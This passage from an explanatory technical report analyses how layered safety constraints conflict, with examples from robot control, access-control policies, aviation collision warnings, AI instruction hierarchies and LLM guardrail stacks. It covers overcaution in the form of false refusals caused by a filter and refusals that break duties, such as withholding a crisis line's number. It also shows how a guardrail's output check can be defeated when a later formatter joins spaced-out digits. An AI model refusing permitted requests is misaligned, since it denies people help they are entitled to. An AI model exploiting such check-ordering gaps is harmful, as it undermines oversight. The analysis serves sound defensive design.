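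Combining barriers is more useful when constraints are alternatives. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, a robot must be to its left, above it, to its right or below it. Each of these is a simple barrier, but the robot cannot satisfy all four at once, and it needs only one. Molnar and Ames approximate the maximum of the four with

h = (1/κ) ln(e^(κh₁) + … + e^(κh₄)) − b/κ.

Without the last term, the function would overestimate the maximum and count some points inside the obstacle as safe. Setting b to ln 4 prevents this, though ln 2 was enough to guide the robot around the obstacle in the simulation because only two barriers meet at each corner. Nesting the formulas allows constraints such as "satisfy A, and either B or C". The combined function for alternatives is a CBF if the compatibility condition holds for the weights the formula produces, so a designer still has to check that condition.

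Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, handle a requirement that at least r of p constraints hold, such as keeping at least three of ten drones over a site. They avoid smoothing, so the safe set stays exact. Let h be the r-th largest of the barrier values. Each barrier must then satisfy

ḣₖ ≥ −α(h + |hₖ − h|).

For barriers at or above h, this is the ordinary condition. Barriers below h may fall faster and even become negative, because the requirement does not depend on them. The method needs only ten inequalities to ensure that at least five of ten constraints are satisfied, whereas listing every acceptable combination would mean listing 638.

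These inequalities can also conflict. Suppose the robot between the wall and the vehicle had to avoid only one of the two collisions, so it could ignore the vehicle. With a gain of 1, the method would still require u ≤ 0.3 for the wall and u ≥ 0.6 for the vehicle, because it relaxes the weaker barrier's condition without dropping it. A gain of at least 1.43 would make the two conditions compatible at this moment. Ong and colleagues leave to future work a full account of when the inequalities are compatible. They note that the problem is milder for teams of robots, because each robot has its own inputs and can satisfy its own conditions.

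### Checking a whole region in advance

Solving the quadratic program shows only whether the conditions are compatible in the robot's current state. By the time a conflict appears, the robot may have no safe action left. Designers therefore want a certificate, a proof made before deployment that the conditions are compatible throughout a region of states.

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues give an exact test of whether the conditions are compatible, for linear systems with straight constraint boundaries. They group the conditions that push the input along the same direction, whether forward or backward. Within a group, each condition sets a lower or an upper limit on the same number. If the groups' directions are linearly independent and the input has no limits, the conditions are compatible exactly when no group's largest lower limit exceeds its smallest upper limit. The test can also include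 limits on the input if they apply to each direction separately.

The method also shows whether a higher gain would help. With one common gain γ, each comparison of limits has the form

a(x) + γs(x) ≥ 0, with s(x) ≥ 0.

In the wall-and-vehicle example, a is −1 and s is the sum of the gaps. If the region is a bounded polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon, the designer only needs to check its corners. If s is zero and a is negative at any corner, no gain can make the conditions compatible, and the designer has to change something other than the gain. Otherwise, each corner has a minimum gain of −a/s, and the whole region needs the largest of these.

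For the body with the weak motor, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues first made the position constraints more cautious, which removed the troublesome state at position 2 and velocity −2.8 from the set of permitted starting states. The smallest common gain that worked throughout the smaller set was then 7/19, about 0.37, and they chose 0.4. The filter also keeps the body inside that set, so the body can never reach a state where the conditions conflict. Certifying only the starting states would not have been enough, because filters that are compatible at the start can conflict later, as the wall-and-vehicle filters did.

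They also simulated an aircraft controlled through its ailerons and rudder, with a pair of limits on each of roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. The three pairs act along only two directions, because the limits on sideslip and load both act through the rudder. A filter that enforced only the roll rate and sideslip limits let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. A filter that enforced all three pairs kept the load to at most 0.00771 g and the other two quantities within their limits. The simulation used a nonlinear aircraft model, but the certificate covers only the linear model used to design the filter.

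For other systems, testing a sample of states does not guarantee that the states between them behave similarly. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2025) gives an example with one state variable x and one input u between 0 and 10, where the conditions are u ≥ x and u ≤ (10 − x)/(4 − x)².

| State x | Smallest permitted u | Largest permitted u | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.625 | yes |
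| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.36 | no |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | yes |

*Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) defines a robust form of compatibility, in which some input satisfies every condition by a margin η. If this holds at a sampled state, an engineer who knows how fast the conditions can change between states can conclude that they are also compatible at nearby states. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of state variables.

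Mousavi, Tan and Ames instead look for structure that extends a check of a few sampled states to all the states between them. Their three certificates assume that the terms in the conditions curve in suitable directions as the state changes.

The first method applies when each input affects all the conditions in the same direction at any given sampled state. It computes a separate range for each input, and any values within those ranges satisfy the conditions throughout the region. The second method looks for one combination of input values that satisfies every condition at every sampled state. In a simulation of three heated rooms that had to stay between 25 and 30°C, opening every heater valve to 0.78 satisfied all six conditions throughout the permitted range.

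The third certificate mixes inputs in the same proportions as states. If a state lies halfway between two samples, its input is the average of theirs. This always works when the input's effect on the barriers doesn't depend on the state, as in linear systems with straight boundaries. In one example, one state required an input between −1 and −0.9, and another required one between 0.9 and 1. No single input suits both states, but the average input, 0, works at the state halfway between them.

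All three certificates are sufficient but not necessary for compatibility, so if they fail, the conditions may or may not be compatible.

### Safe but stuck

Even when the conditions are always compatible, a robot may obey its filter and never finish its task. Suppose its goal is at (0, 0), a circular obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (2, 0), and the robot has reached the far edge of the obstacle at (3, 0). The controller steers straight at the goal, which lies behind the obstacle, but the filter blocks any inward motion. The permitted velocity nearest to the controller's command is zero, so the robot stops there permanently.

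The stopping point matters in practice if robots slightly to one side of the line also end up there. Suppose the controller outputs a velocity of (−k₁x, −k₂y) at position (x, y). If k₂ is less than 3k₁, a robot just off the line slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal. If k₂ is greater than 3k₁, the controller corrects the sideways offset so strongly that it pulls the robot back to the stopping point, and robots from a region of starting positions get stuck.

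According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a linear controller with a filter cannot avoid creating an unwanted stopping point around a circular obstacle. At best, there is only one and it is unstable, so a small disturbance can free the robot. In a simulation, the initial controller had a stable stopping point that trapped some of the robots. After the researchers trained the controller together with the filter, every simulated robot reached the goal.

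A straight boundary can cause the same trouble. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, analyse systems with two state variables, such as a trolley on a damped spring that pulls it back to position 0. Let its position be s and its velocity v, and suppose a filter enforces

v ≥ s/2 − 1.

At s = 2 the constraint forbids the trolley from moving backwards. If it is at rest there, the filter cancels the spring's pull and the trolley stays put. Beyond 2 the constraint requires it to move outwards, and faster the farther it goes. Its distance from 2 then grows at least exponentially, so no filter that enforces this constraint can bring it back.

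When the trolley starts closer to 0, whether it returns depends on the gain. Kiss and colleagues find that, with light damping, the critical gain in this example is about 0.30, measured relative to the spring's natural frequency. Below that gain, the trolley returns only if it starts inside a closed curve around its resting state. If it starts just outside the curve, its swings grow until it escapes. If the constraint were v ≥ −s/2 − 1 instead, the trolley would return to 0 from every starting state with any positive gain. A designer can tell the two cases apart by working out whether motion along the constraint's boundary dies away or grows.

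In *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026) extend the analysis to any number of state variables. They prove that some trajectories grow without limit if the equations that apply while the filter is active have a positive real eigenvalue, which corresponds to a direction of exponential growth. They also show how to use a standard type of convex optimisation to search for a controller that remains stable once the filter is added. Kiss and colleagues note from an earlier four-variable example that a system with more than two state variables can oscillate forever, even if it would be stable both with the filter always active and with it always inactive.

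Adding progress towards the goal as another strict condition does not free the robot behind the obstacle. At (3, 0), moving closer to the goal requires a velocity to the left, which the barrier rules out. Where the robot previously stopped, it now has no velocity that satisfies both conditions.

Some designs therefore add a slack variable to the progress condition, so that the program can miss the target at a price. Tan and Dimarogonas, in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, show that this can create stopping points far from any obstacle. Their formula can be applied to a system that drifts away from its target at 0, with ẋ = x + u. Suppose the program requires x²/2 to fall at a rate of at least x², and charges ½u² for the input and ½ × 100δ² for missing that rate by δ. The best input is then

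u = −2x³ / (0.01 + x²),

which exactly balances the drift at x = 0.1 and x = −0.1. The system settles at one of those points instead of at 0, because close to the target it is cheaper to accept the slack than to push harder. Raising the price brings the points closer to 0 but never removes them. Tan and Dimarogonas modify the program so that no unwanted stopping points remain inside the safe set, but on its boundary they can rule out only one of the possible types.

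## What should give way when the constraints cannot all be met?

When constraints conflict, someone has to decide which one the system will break and by how much. Many stacks don't require this decision because they contain only prohibitions, all of which the system can satisfy by doing nothing.

### Duties and prohibitions

A prohibition rules out certain outputs or actions, whereas a duty requires a particular one. A chatbot that refuses to answer reveals no card numbers, gives no medical advice and insults nobody. If refusing satisfies each prohibition separately, it satisfies all of them together, however many there are.

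Rules can conflict only when one of them requires an action or when no action is neutral. Suppose one rule requires a chatbot to give a crisis line's number to anyone who mentions suicide, and another bans phone numbers from all replies. When someone mentions suicide, no reply can satisfy both rules, and a refusal breaks the first. If a stack of gates enforced these rules, it would block every reply and return its fallback, so the person would get no number.

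Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, gives a similar case for AI agents. One policy stops an agent from sending e-mail, while another requires it to message an emergency contact if the user is at risk of self-harm. Researchers in access control, the branch of security that decides who may use which files and tools, have long studied such duties, which they call obligations. They look for cases where a user must do something but lacks permission to do it. Programs can search for these cases in advance because engineers write access policies in formal languages. Baracaldo points out that rules for AI systems are usually written in ordinary prose, which does not allow that kind of analysis.

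The robot between the wall and the approaching vehicle had no duty to act. Its filters only prohibited collisions, but standing still would have led to one. Refusing a request is not always neutral either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, tells models to follow instructions unless a request falls into certain categories, so refusing a harmless request breaks a duty. It describes harmful requests as a conflict between "empowering the user and preventing harm".

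Sometimes the best remedy is to change a rule. If the ban on phone numbers exempts published crisis lines, the conflict disappears and nobody loses anything. When both rules matter as written, the designer can relax both slightly or rank one above the other.

### Sharing a violation

Slack is a variable that lets a constraint be broken by a measured amount at a price. Suppose one layer demands u ≥ 2 and another demands u ≤ 1. With slacks s and t, neither of them negative, the demands become

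u ≥ 2 − s and u ≤ 1 + t.

For any u between 1 and 2, the smallest possible slacks are s = 2 − u and t = u − 1, which add up to 1. The program then picks the u with the lowest total penalty.

| Price | Chosen u | Violation of u ≥ 2 | Violation of u ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s² + t² | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9s² + t² | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 9s + t | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Strict priority for u ≥ 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With equally weighted squared penalties, the solution violates both constraints. If the first slack has a weight of w and the second a weight of 1, the total penalty is lowest where w(2 − u) = u − 1, which gives a first slack of s = 1/(w + 1). A larger w shrinks the violation of the first constraint but never removes it, because the square of a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the total. Linear penalties don't flatten out near zero. With linear weights of 9 and 1, raising u from 1 to 2 lowers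 the first penalty by 9 and raises the second by 1, so the solution is u = 2. Any linear weight above 1 on the first slack gives the same result. With equal linear weights, every value of u from 1 to 2 has the same total penalty, so the solver's choice is arbitrary.

Linear penalties give the same result as strict priority in this example, but adding a layer can change that. If three layers each require u ≤ 1 with a penalty of 4 per unit, their combined penalty is 12, which exceeds the 9, so the solution becomes u = 1. Under strict priority, a higher-ranked requirement overrides any number of lower-ranked ones.

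Whether to split a violation between two constraints depends on how the harm grows with the size of the violation. If harm grows with the square of the violation, two violations of 0.5 do half as much harm as one violation of 1. If any violation does the full harm, splitting it doubles the harm. For example, printing half of the crisis line's number would be useless to the person who needs it and could still break the ban.

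Sharing the shortfall delays the first collision for the robot between the wall and the vehicle. When one filter always prevailed, the first collision came after about 0.36 or 0.27 seconds, depending on which filter it was. If the robot instead splits the shortfall equally at every instant, it starts at 0.55 metres per second and the first collision comes after about 0.44 seconds. The extra time is useful if the vehicle might brake.

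### Ranking the constraints

Running the most important layer last guarantees that its constraint is met, but it can violate the others unnecessarily. In the two-motor example, running layer B last gave (1, 1), which broke A's constraint although (0, 0) satisfied both. A ranked program avoids this by minimizing the violation at each rank before moving to the next.

Xie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, solve three problems in a row for a controller with a safety condition and a progress condition:

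1. Find the smallest slack that the safety condition needs, whatever this costs in progress.
2. Hold that slack fixed and find the smallest slack for the progress condition.
3. Hold both slacks fixed and find the permitted input nearest to the one the ordinary controller wants.

The sequence always has a solution, because slack can absorb any conflict and the hardware limits allow at least one input. Xie and colleagues show that, as the weights on the higher ranks grow without limit, the solution of a single program with weighted slacks approaches that of the sequence. The formula 1/(w + 1) shows this convergence in the small example.

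The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that lets the program adjust the barrier's gain by adding a factor ω to the condition: ḣ ≥ −ωγh, where γ is the original gain. The program can then always find an input, but the input may not be safe. If a car already follows another too closely, h is negative, and a negative ω allows h to fall further. In the paper's example, the car speeds up and collides.

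### A four-legged robot between two dangers

Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, apply ranking to a walking robot that has to pass two dangerous regions. Its condition for the worse region is strict, and its condition for the milder one has slack:

ḣ₁ ≥ −α(h₁) and ḣ₂ ≥ −α(h₂) − δ.

Here α is an increasing function that plays the part of the constant gain used earlier. Their "relaxed" program chooses the input u and the slack δ that minimise

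λ_u‖u − u_d‖² + λ_δδ²,

where u_d is the input that would keep the robot on its planned path. The path and the milder danger therefore compete in the same sum. Suppose the strict demand is u ≥ 2, the relaxed demand is u ≤ 1, and the planner wants 5. With equal weights the program returns 3, which violates the relaxed demand by 2. The nested method of Xie and colleagues would return 2, because it minimises the violation before it considers the planner.

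Lee and colleagues also propose a "hierarchical" program. It first computes the input that the robot would receive if the milder danger were the only one. The slack then measures how far ḣ₂ differs from its value under that input. The weight on the slack is γ₀ outside the milder region and rises inside it to

γ₀(1 + Δγ|h₂|),

so the price increases as the robot goes deeper. Lee and colleagues chose γ₀ and Δγ by simulating random pairs and scoring each run on how closely the robot followed its path, how near it finished to the goal and how much slack it used.

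In simulation, the relaxed program took the robot through the centre of the milder region, while the hierarchical one steered it away, which took it off the planned path. With very large weights, the robot went so far off the path that it had trouble returning.

They then tested both programs on a real A1 robot. Heavy boxes marked the worse region, and artificial turf marked the milder one, with a lighter box at its centre. The robot reached its goal under both programs, but it hit the lighter box under the relaxed program and avoided it under the hierarchical one.

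The two programs are more alike than this result suggests. If no input satisfies both conditions, and the planned input already breaks the milder one, both programs require the same slack for every input that the strict condition permits. With equal weights they would then choose the same input, so the weights may explain much of the difference between the two runs.

Lee and colleagues found that, with three or more dangers, a single program containing all the slacks was too sensitive to its weights. If the weights were badly chosen, the program could reduce a minor violation by increasing a major one. So they also give a version that works down the ranking, fixing each slack before computing the next.

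### A robot arm with a person holding on

Safety constraints do not all have to rank above other goals. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot arm that a person moves by a handle, as a patient might during rehabilitation. The arm should feel right at the handle, but its kinetic energy should stay low in case it hits someone. The proper energy limit is uncertain because it depends on the person and the kind of contact.

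Luo and colleagues place collision avoidance and the limits on the joints in a set S₀ of strict constraints that the program may never relax. Each later rank then chooses its best result from what the ranks above have left open:

1. Keep the forces at the handle as close as possible to what the ordinary controller intends.
2. Keep the kinetic energy below its limit, with as little slack as possible.
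3. Keep the arm's remaining motion close to what the controller intends.

After each step, the program adds the result as a new constraint, so the set of permitted inputs can only shrink and a lower rank can never undo what a higher one achieved. The method works well on this arm because the arm has seven joints, more than it needs to place the handle. It can move its elbow while the handle stays in place, which lets it save energy without changing what the person feels.

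The experiments used a Franka Emika Panda arm that received new motor commands 1,000 times a second. In one, Luo and colleagues suddenly shifted the arm's resting position by 20 centimetres. A single program with a strict energy limit stayed within that limit throughout but changed the forces at the handle. The ranked program kept those forces exactly as intended but let the energy exceed its original limit.

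In the other experiment, they applied a simulated force that swung up to 25 newtons in each direction, and they tried both rankings. The arm never exceeded the energy limit when that limit was ranked first. With the handle ranked first, the arm behaved more as intended at the handle but slightly exceeded the limit. Both rankings worked as designed, although no person was holding the handle.

Ranking does not help when strict constraints conflict with one another. If S₀ is empty, the program has no solution at any rank. Luo and colleagues suggest guiding the person away from such situations, for example through a virtual-reality headset.

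### Deny, permit or take the first rule

Slack only works for a quantity that can be a little too high or too low. Many rules can only permit or deny a request, and access control has standard ways of combining their results. Under "deny overrides", the system denies a request if any applicable rule denies it. Under "permit overrides", it permits the request if any applicable rule permits it. Under "first applicable", the system checks the rules in order and applies the first one that covers the request, as many network firewalls do.

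Suppose one rule denies all e-mail and another permits messages to an emergency contact during an emergency. If the agent asks to e-mail that contact during an emergency, both rules apply.

| Combining rule | E-mail rule listed first | Emergency rule listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | denied | denied |
| Permit overrides | permitted | permitted |
| First applicable | denied | permitted |

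Only the last method depends on order. The results of the other two depend on whether a certain verdict occurs anywhere in the list, which reordering does not change. The order of a stack of ideal gates does not matter because the stack works by deny overrides.

Order dependence is useful here if the author of the list understands it. A narrow exception placed above a general rule can apply without permitting everything else. But a general denial added at the top disables every exception below it, even though the text of those exceptions hasn't changed. Permit overrides has the opposite weakness, since one carelessly broad permission cancels every denial it overlaps.

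None of these methods makes the agent send the message, because permitting an action does not require it. According to Baracaldo, some access-control systems can therefore return obligations with a verdict, and the component that enforces the verdict must carry them out. Hospitals also use "break-the-glass" rules, which suspend a normal denial in specific circumstances. For example, an emergency doctor who is not a patient's regular physician may open that patient's chart, because a delay could be fatal.

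### How language models handle dependent rules

Baracaldo reports that Open Policy Agent, a program that evaluates access rules, offers explicit deny and permit overrides. Chatbot toolkits often choose between policies differently. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, for example, converts the user's exchange with the model into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. It then applies the policy whose embedding is nearest.

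Nearness measures how similar two texts are, not which policy matters more. The message "e-mail my sister, I'm not safe" might be nearer to a policy about e-mail than to one about emergencies, and a small change of wording might reverse the result. Baracaldo objects that relying on nearness brings chance into a decision that ought to be deterministic. She also finds that no current method gives formal guarantees when a loosely worded content policy conflicts with a strict access rule.

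A designer could instead give a language model the whole policy and let it work out which rules apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model must list exactly the rules the chatbot violated.

The easiest policies contain only rules that a model can judge separately. The middle level adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditional rules, which can make another rule stricter. In one conversation, the chatbot breaks a basic rule by advising on the use of a named person's social-media posts without saying that its advice is not legal advice. The user faces a deadline and pressure from an editor, which triggers an exception that waives the basic rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting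 data until lawyers approve. The chatbot does not do this, so it violates the exception instead. The hardest policies express the same kinds of rules in an invented framework, so that a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety.

The table gives the percentage of conversations for which a system named exactly the right rules.

| System and method | Separate rules | Dependent rules | Invented framework |
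|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

Dependence does not explain the whole drop from the first column to the second, because the policies also grow from 16.1 rules on average to 28.7, and a longer list leaves more room for error. If a model judged every rule independently and with the same accuracy, a score of 54% on the shorter list would imply about 33% on the longer one, close to GPT-5.5's 35.3%. The same calculation predicts 28% for the invented framework, but GPT-5.5 scored only 12.9%, so the unfamiliar terms also made the task harder.

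Other results do suggest dependence. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors by type of rule, exceptions caused the most errors at the middle level for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, despite other details showing that it did not apply.

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built to check text against a given policy, scored 2.0% on dependent rules, but 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time. The researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy that affected each rule. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding which rules affect one another, and an engineer could record those links when writing the policy. Judging rules one at a time requires a separate query for each rule, or nearly 30 for a typical conversation.

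Letting a model work in steps also helped. On a sample of 900 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 went from 33.3% to 41.1% on dependent rules when it ran inside Claude Code, a program that lets it break a task down and check its intermediate results. It barely improved on separate rules.

An exact match is a stricter standard than a gate has to meet, because a gate only has to detect whether the chatbot broke any rule. The labels are also imperfect. Other language models assigned them by majority vote, and human experts agreed with over 90% of those they reviewed. But a system that chooses which rule gives way has to identify which rules apply, and the models did that unreliably.

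### A published ranking of instructions

Developers of language models also rank the sources of instructions. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a UCSF guide, lists the levels in OpenAI's specification, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI writes the root and system rules, developers build products on the model, and users talk to it. Guideline-level defaults for matters such as tone rank below all four.

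According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), neither developers nor users can override the root and system rules. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the safety rule prevails. If a user asks for a comic insult, the model should follow the request, because the default against abuse ranks below it. A model may change its default style in response to hints in the conversation, but it should depart from its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed.

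OpenAI describes its top-ranking rules as "mostly prohibitive". This makes conflicts among them unlikely, since a model can usually satisfy a set of prohibitions by declining. The ranking settles conflicts between levels. For conflicts within a level, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on a 2025 version of the spec, reports that explicit instructions override implicit ones, and then later instructions override earlier ones. This last tie-break is like the first-applicable method in reverse.

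OpenAI intends its models to follow the ranking but acknowledges that they do not fully do so yet. Baracaldo cites a benchmark in which current models failed to follow such hierarchies when instructions from different levels conflicted. She calls rules that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement, because nothing outside the model makes it comply. A ranking that exists only in a prompt has the same weakness.

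### Terrain before traffic

Airliners use a simple ranking that has to work within seconds. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS II, warns pilots about nearby aircraft in two stages. A traffic advisory shows where the other aircraft is. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed. This typically happens 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach.

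An aircraft's collision avoidance system, TCAS, might call for a descent to avoid another aircraft while the separate terrain warning system calls for a climb. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Systems (TCAS II)* (2014), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives terrain warnings priority. When a higher-priority warning occurs, such as one for terrain or windshear (a sudden change in the wind), TCAS automatically reverts to traffic advisories only. It still shows the pilot where the other aircraft is but stops giving orders, so the pilot never hears two contradictory commands.

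Low altitude alone also limits TCAS's options. TCAS does not order a descent when the aircraft is descending below 1,000 feet above the ground or climbing below 1,200 feet. It gives no resolution advisories at all when the aircraft is descending below 900 feet or climbing below 1,100 feet.

Installers can also stop TCAS from ordering a climb if the aircraft lacks the power to follow the order. The FAA advises doing this sparingly, because TCAS then has to use a different manoeuvre and is more likely to send the aircraft through the other one's altitude. That is riskier if the other pilot also manoeuvres. A constraint that protects against one danger can thus leave only worse responses to another, and designers have to weigh the two in advance.

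### Fixed priorities or judgement in context?

Fixed priorities work well in a cockpit, where there are few warnings, their order makes sense in nearly every case, and nobody has time to deliberate. A fixed ranking also lets an engineer work out before deployment which constraint will give way in any foreseen conflict. If a model judges each case instead, the engineer can only test a sample of its decisions.

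OpenAI adds that explicit rules help because a model sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation or what other safeguards exist. Rules make its behaviour more consistent across similar requests, and they let outsiders tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or a decision. OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence would not make such rules unnecessary, because people disagree about how to weigh freedom against harm. If the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", the model would settle those disagreements itself, and there would be no written rule for anyone to dispute. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* likewise favours a fixed chain of command, at least for now and for practical purposes.

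The case for judgement begins with situations that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which introduces a similar document for the company's Claude models, accepts that firm rules make behaviour more predictable, transparent and testable. It keeps some, called "hard constraints", for especially high-stakes matters. But it warns that a model can apply rules badly in new situations or by following them too rigidly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) therefore generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and aims for a model that understands its situation well enough to construct the rules itself.

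Another drawback of strict ranking is that it accepts any violation of a lower constraint, however large, to avoid the slightest violation of a higher one. In the example with u ≥ 2 and u ≤ 1, a designer who cares about both constraints might accept 1.99 if the last hundredth carried a very large penalty. Unlike strict ranking, slack can express this trade-off.

The two companies differ more in emphasis than in structure, since both combine a few fixed rules with judgement in other cases. OpenAI also gives its models lists of considerations to weigh in grey areas, such as avoiding irreversible actions, and Anthropic also has rules that no argument should override. This arrangement is easiest to defend when the fixed rules are all prohibitions that the model can satisfy together by declining. If they included a duty, such as always giving the crisis line's number, it could conflict with a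 prohibition, and the fixed rules would then need their own ranking.

Exceptions seem to let a fixed ranking handle unusual cases, as the break-the-glass rule does in hospitals, but somebody has to judge whether each exception applies. Zhang and colleagues found that language models often got this wrong by applying exceptions too readily, so each exception brings back some of the uncertainty that the ranking was meant to remove. Exceptions avoid this problem when a program can check the condition, such as the doctor's assignment to the emergency room, but not when the condition depends on the meaning of a conversation.

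In the cockpit, the fixed ranking only determines which commands the pilot hears. The FAA treats TCAS as a supplement to the pilot, who keeps the primary responsibility for avoiding a collision and can deviate from its advice. An AI agent that acts on its own has no person in this role unless its designers include one.

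## How do checks and rewriters interfere around a language model?

The safety layers around a language model work on text, which has no distances or angles that could be used to predict whether two layers will interfere. The survival test still applies, because a later step can undo an earlier guarantee if it can turn an acceptable text into an unacceptable one. The model, which sits in the middle of the stack, fails this test because it can answer an acceptable prompt with an unacceptable reply, so the reply needs its own checks.

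### One request from start to finish

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a lightweight filter looks for known patterns, a classifier then classifies the text by meaning, and validators check format and compliance with business rules. Engineers can buy or download most of these parts. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions such controls check, lists Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive data, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts and replies.

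Suppose an online shop runs such a stack, and a customer writes: "My parcel never came. Where will the refund go? My address is ana@example.com."

| Step | What happens to this request | Judges or changes? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pattern check | Looks for card numbers and finds none | judges |
| 2. Input classifier | Scores the message for harmful content and passes it | judges |
| 3. Redaction | Replaces the e-mail address with "[EMAIL]" | changes the text |
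| 4. System prompt | Adds the shop's standing instructions and the order record | changes the text |
| 5. Model | Writes a reply | produces new text |
| 6. Output check | Looks for account numbers and harmful content | judges |
| 7. Formatter | Tidies the spacing and layout | changes the text |

Steps 1 and 2 are neighbouring gates, so the shop can swap them without changing which messages get through. Swapping a gate with a step that changes the text may change the gate's verdict. Some stacks also contain loops. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that guardrails can make the model retry, so a deployed system may behave quite differently from the model alone.

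Counting outcomes at each step shows which layer caused them. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) did this for a filter called Jev that screens prompts before they reach a model. On a set of harmless prompts, Jev blocked 24 and the model refused another 3. An operator who knew only the total of 27 might have retrained the model, although the filter caused most of the false refusals.

The same study tested a second arrangement, in which Jev blocks prompts with high risk scores and reviews replies to prompts with medium scores. Replies to low-scoring prompts go out without review. An earlier step that lowers a prompt's score can therefore prevent its reply from being reviewed.

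### Checks that run too early

Suppose the shop's account numbers have eight digits, and its output check blocks any reply with eight digits in a row. The model writes the refund account as "4 0 2 7 7 1 9 5", and the check passes the reply because spaces separate the digits. The formatter then removes the spaces between single digits. Both steps worked as designed, but the reply goes out with the number 40277195, which the check would have blocked.

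Software engineers have known about this fault for decades. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a list of common software weaknesses. Its entry *CWE-179*, from 2006, covers programs that validate an input before a protective step modifies it. The list has separate entries for two versions of the mistake.

MITRE's *CWE-180* describes programs that check an input before canonicalising it, which means converting different ways of writing the same thing to one standard form. In its example, a program accepts any file path that begins with the name of a safe folder, and only then works out where the path leads. A path can contain instructions to go back up a folder, so it can begin in the safe folder and end outside it. The remedy is to convert the path first and check the result.

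In MITRE's *CWE-181*, a script rejects folder names that contain two dots in a row, and then filters out a certain punctuation mark. A name with that mark between two dots passes the check, and the filter then brings the dots together. The shop's formatter likewise brings digits together by deleting the spaces between them.

MITRE says these errors usually come from badly implemented defences, and expects them to become more common as more programmers write defensive code. Adding a redactor to a stack can therefore weaken an existing check.

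An engineer can often tell which rules a formatter might break. One that only deletes characters cannot break a maximum length or a ban on a single character, but it can break a ban on a longer sequence by deleting the text that separates two parts of that sequence. A filter can even break its own rule this way. For example, a filter that deletes every "ab" in one pass turns "aabb" into "ab". Repeating the filter until nothing changes fixes this, and the process must end because every deletion shortens the text.

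The shop could run its output check after the formatter, so that the check covers the text the customer will read. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a similar precaution for corrections. When a reply breaks a rule, its safeguard can have the model repair the reply, then check the new version before sending it. The safeguard must hold the reply back until this check is complete. If the reply appears word by word, the user will have read the beginning before the check finishes, and *PLLuM* notes that the user's own program would need a way to withdraw it.

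### Checks that run too late

Putting every check at the end causes the opposite problem, because earlier steps may have removed evidence that a check needs. Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot for a newsletter poem about how lazy and smelly Ben Ortiz from the loading bay is. The company bans insults aimed at real people, but its redactor has already replaced the name with "[NAME]", so the check can't distinguish this request from one for a rude poem about Ebenezer Scrooge. If a later step restores the name, the poem will insult Ben by name.

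No improvement to the later check can recover what the redactor removed. Write T for the redactor, G for the later gate, and x and x′ for two messages that become identical after redaction. Then

T(x) = T(x′) implies G(T(x)) = G(T(x′)).

If one message is harmful and the other harmless, the gate must either miss the first or refuse the second.

The company could check for insults before it redacts names, but the redactor may be there to keep personal data away from the checking service. In agentgateway's example configuration, a step masks social security and card numbers in replies before a custom checking service receives them, so the service can't base its verdict on those numbers. A more informative placeholder, such as "[COLLEAGUE]" or "[FICTIONAL CHARACTER]", would preserve the distinction the insult check needs, but the team that builds the redactor would then have to know what the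 later checks look for.

Rephrasing a reply could push its score across a gate's threshold, even if the meaning stays the same. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models, language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, gave different scores to paraphrases of the same reply. The scores varied more for smaller guard models.

### Judging a reply without its prompt

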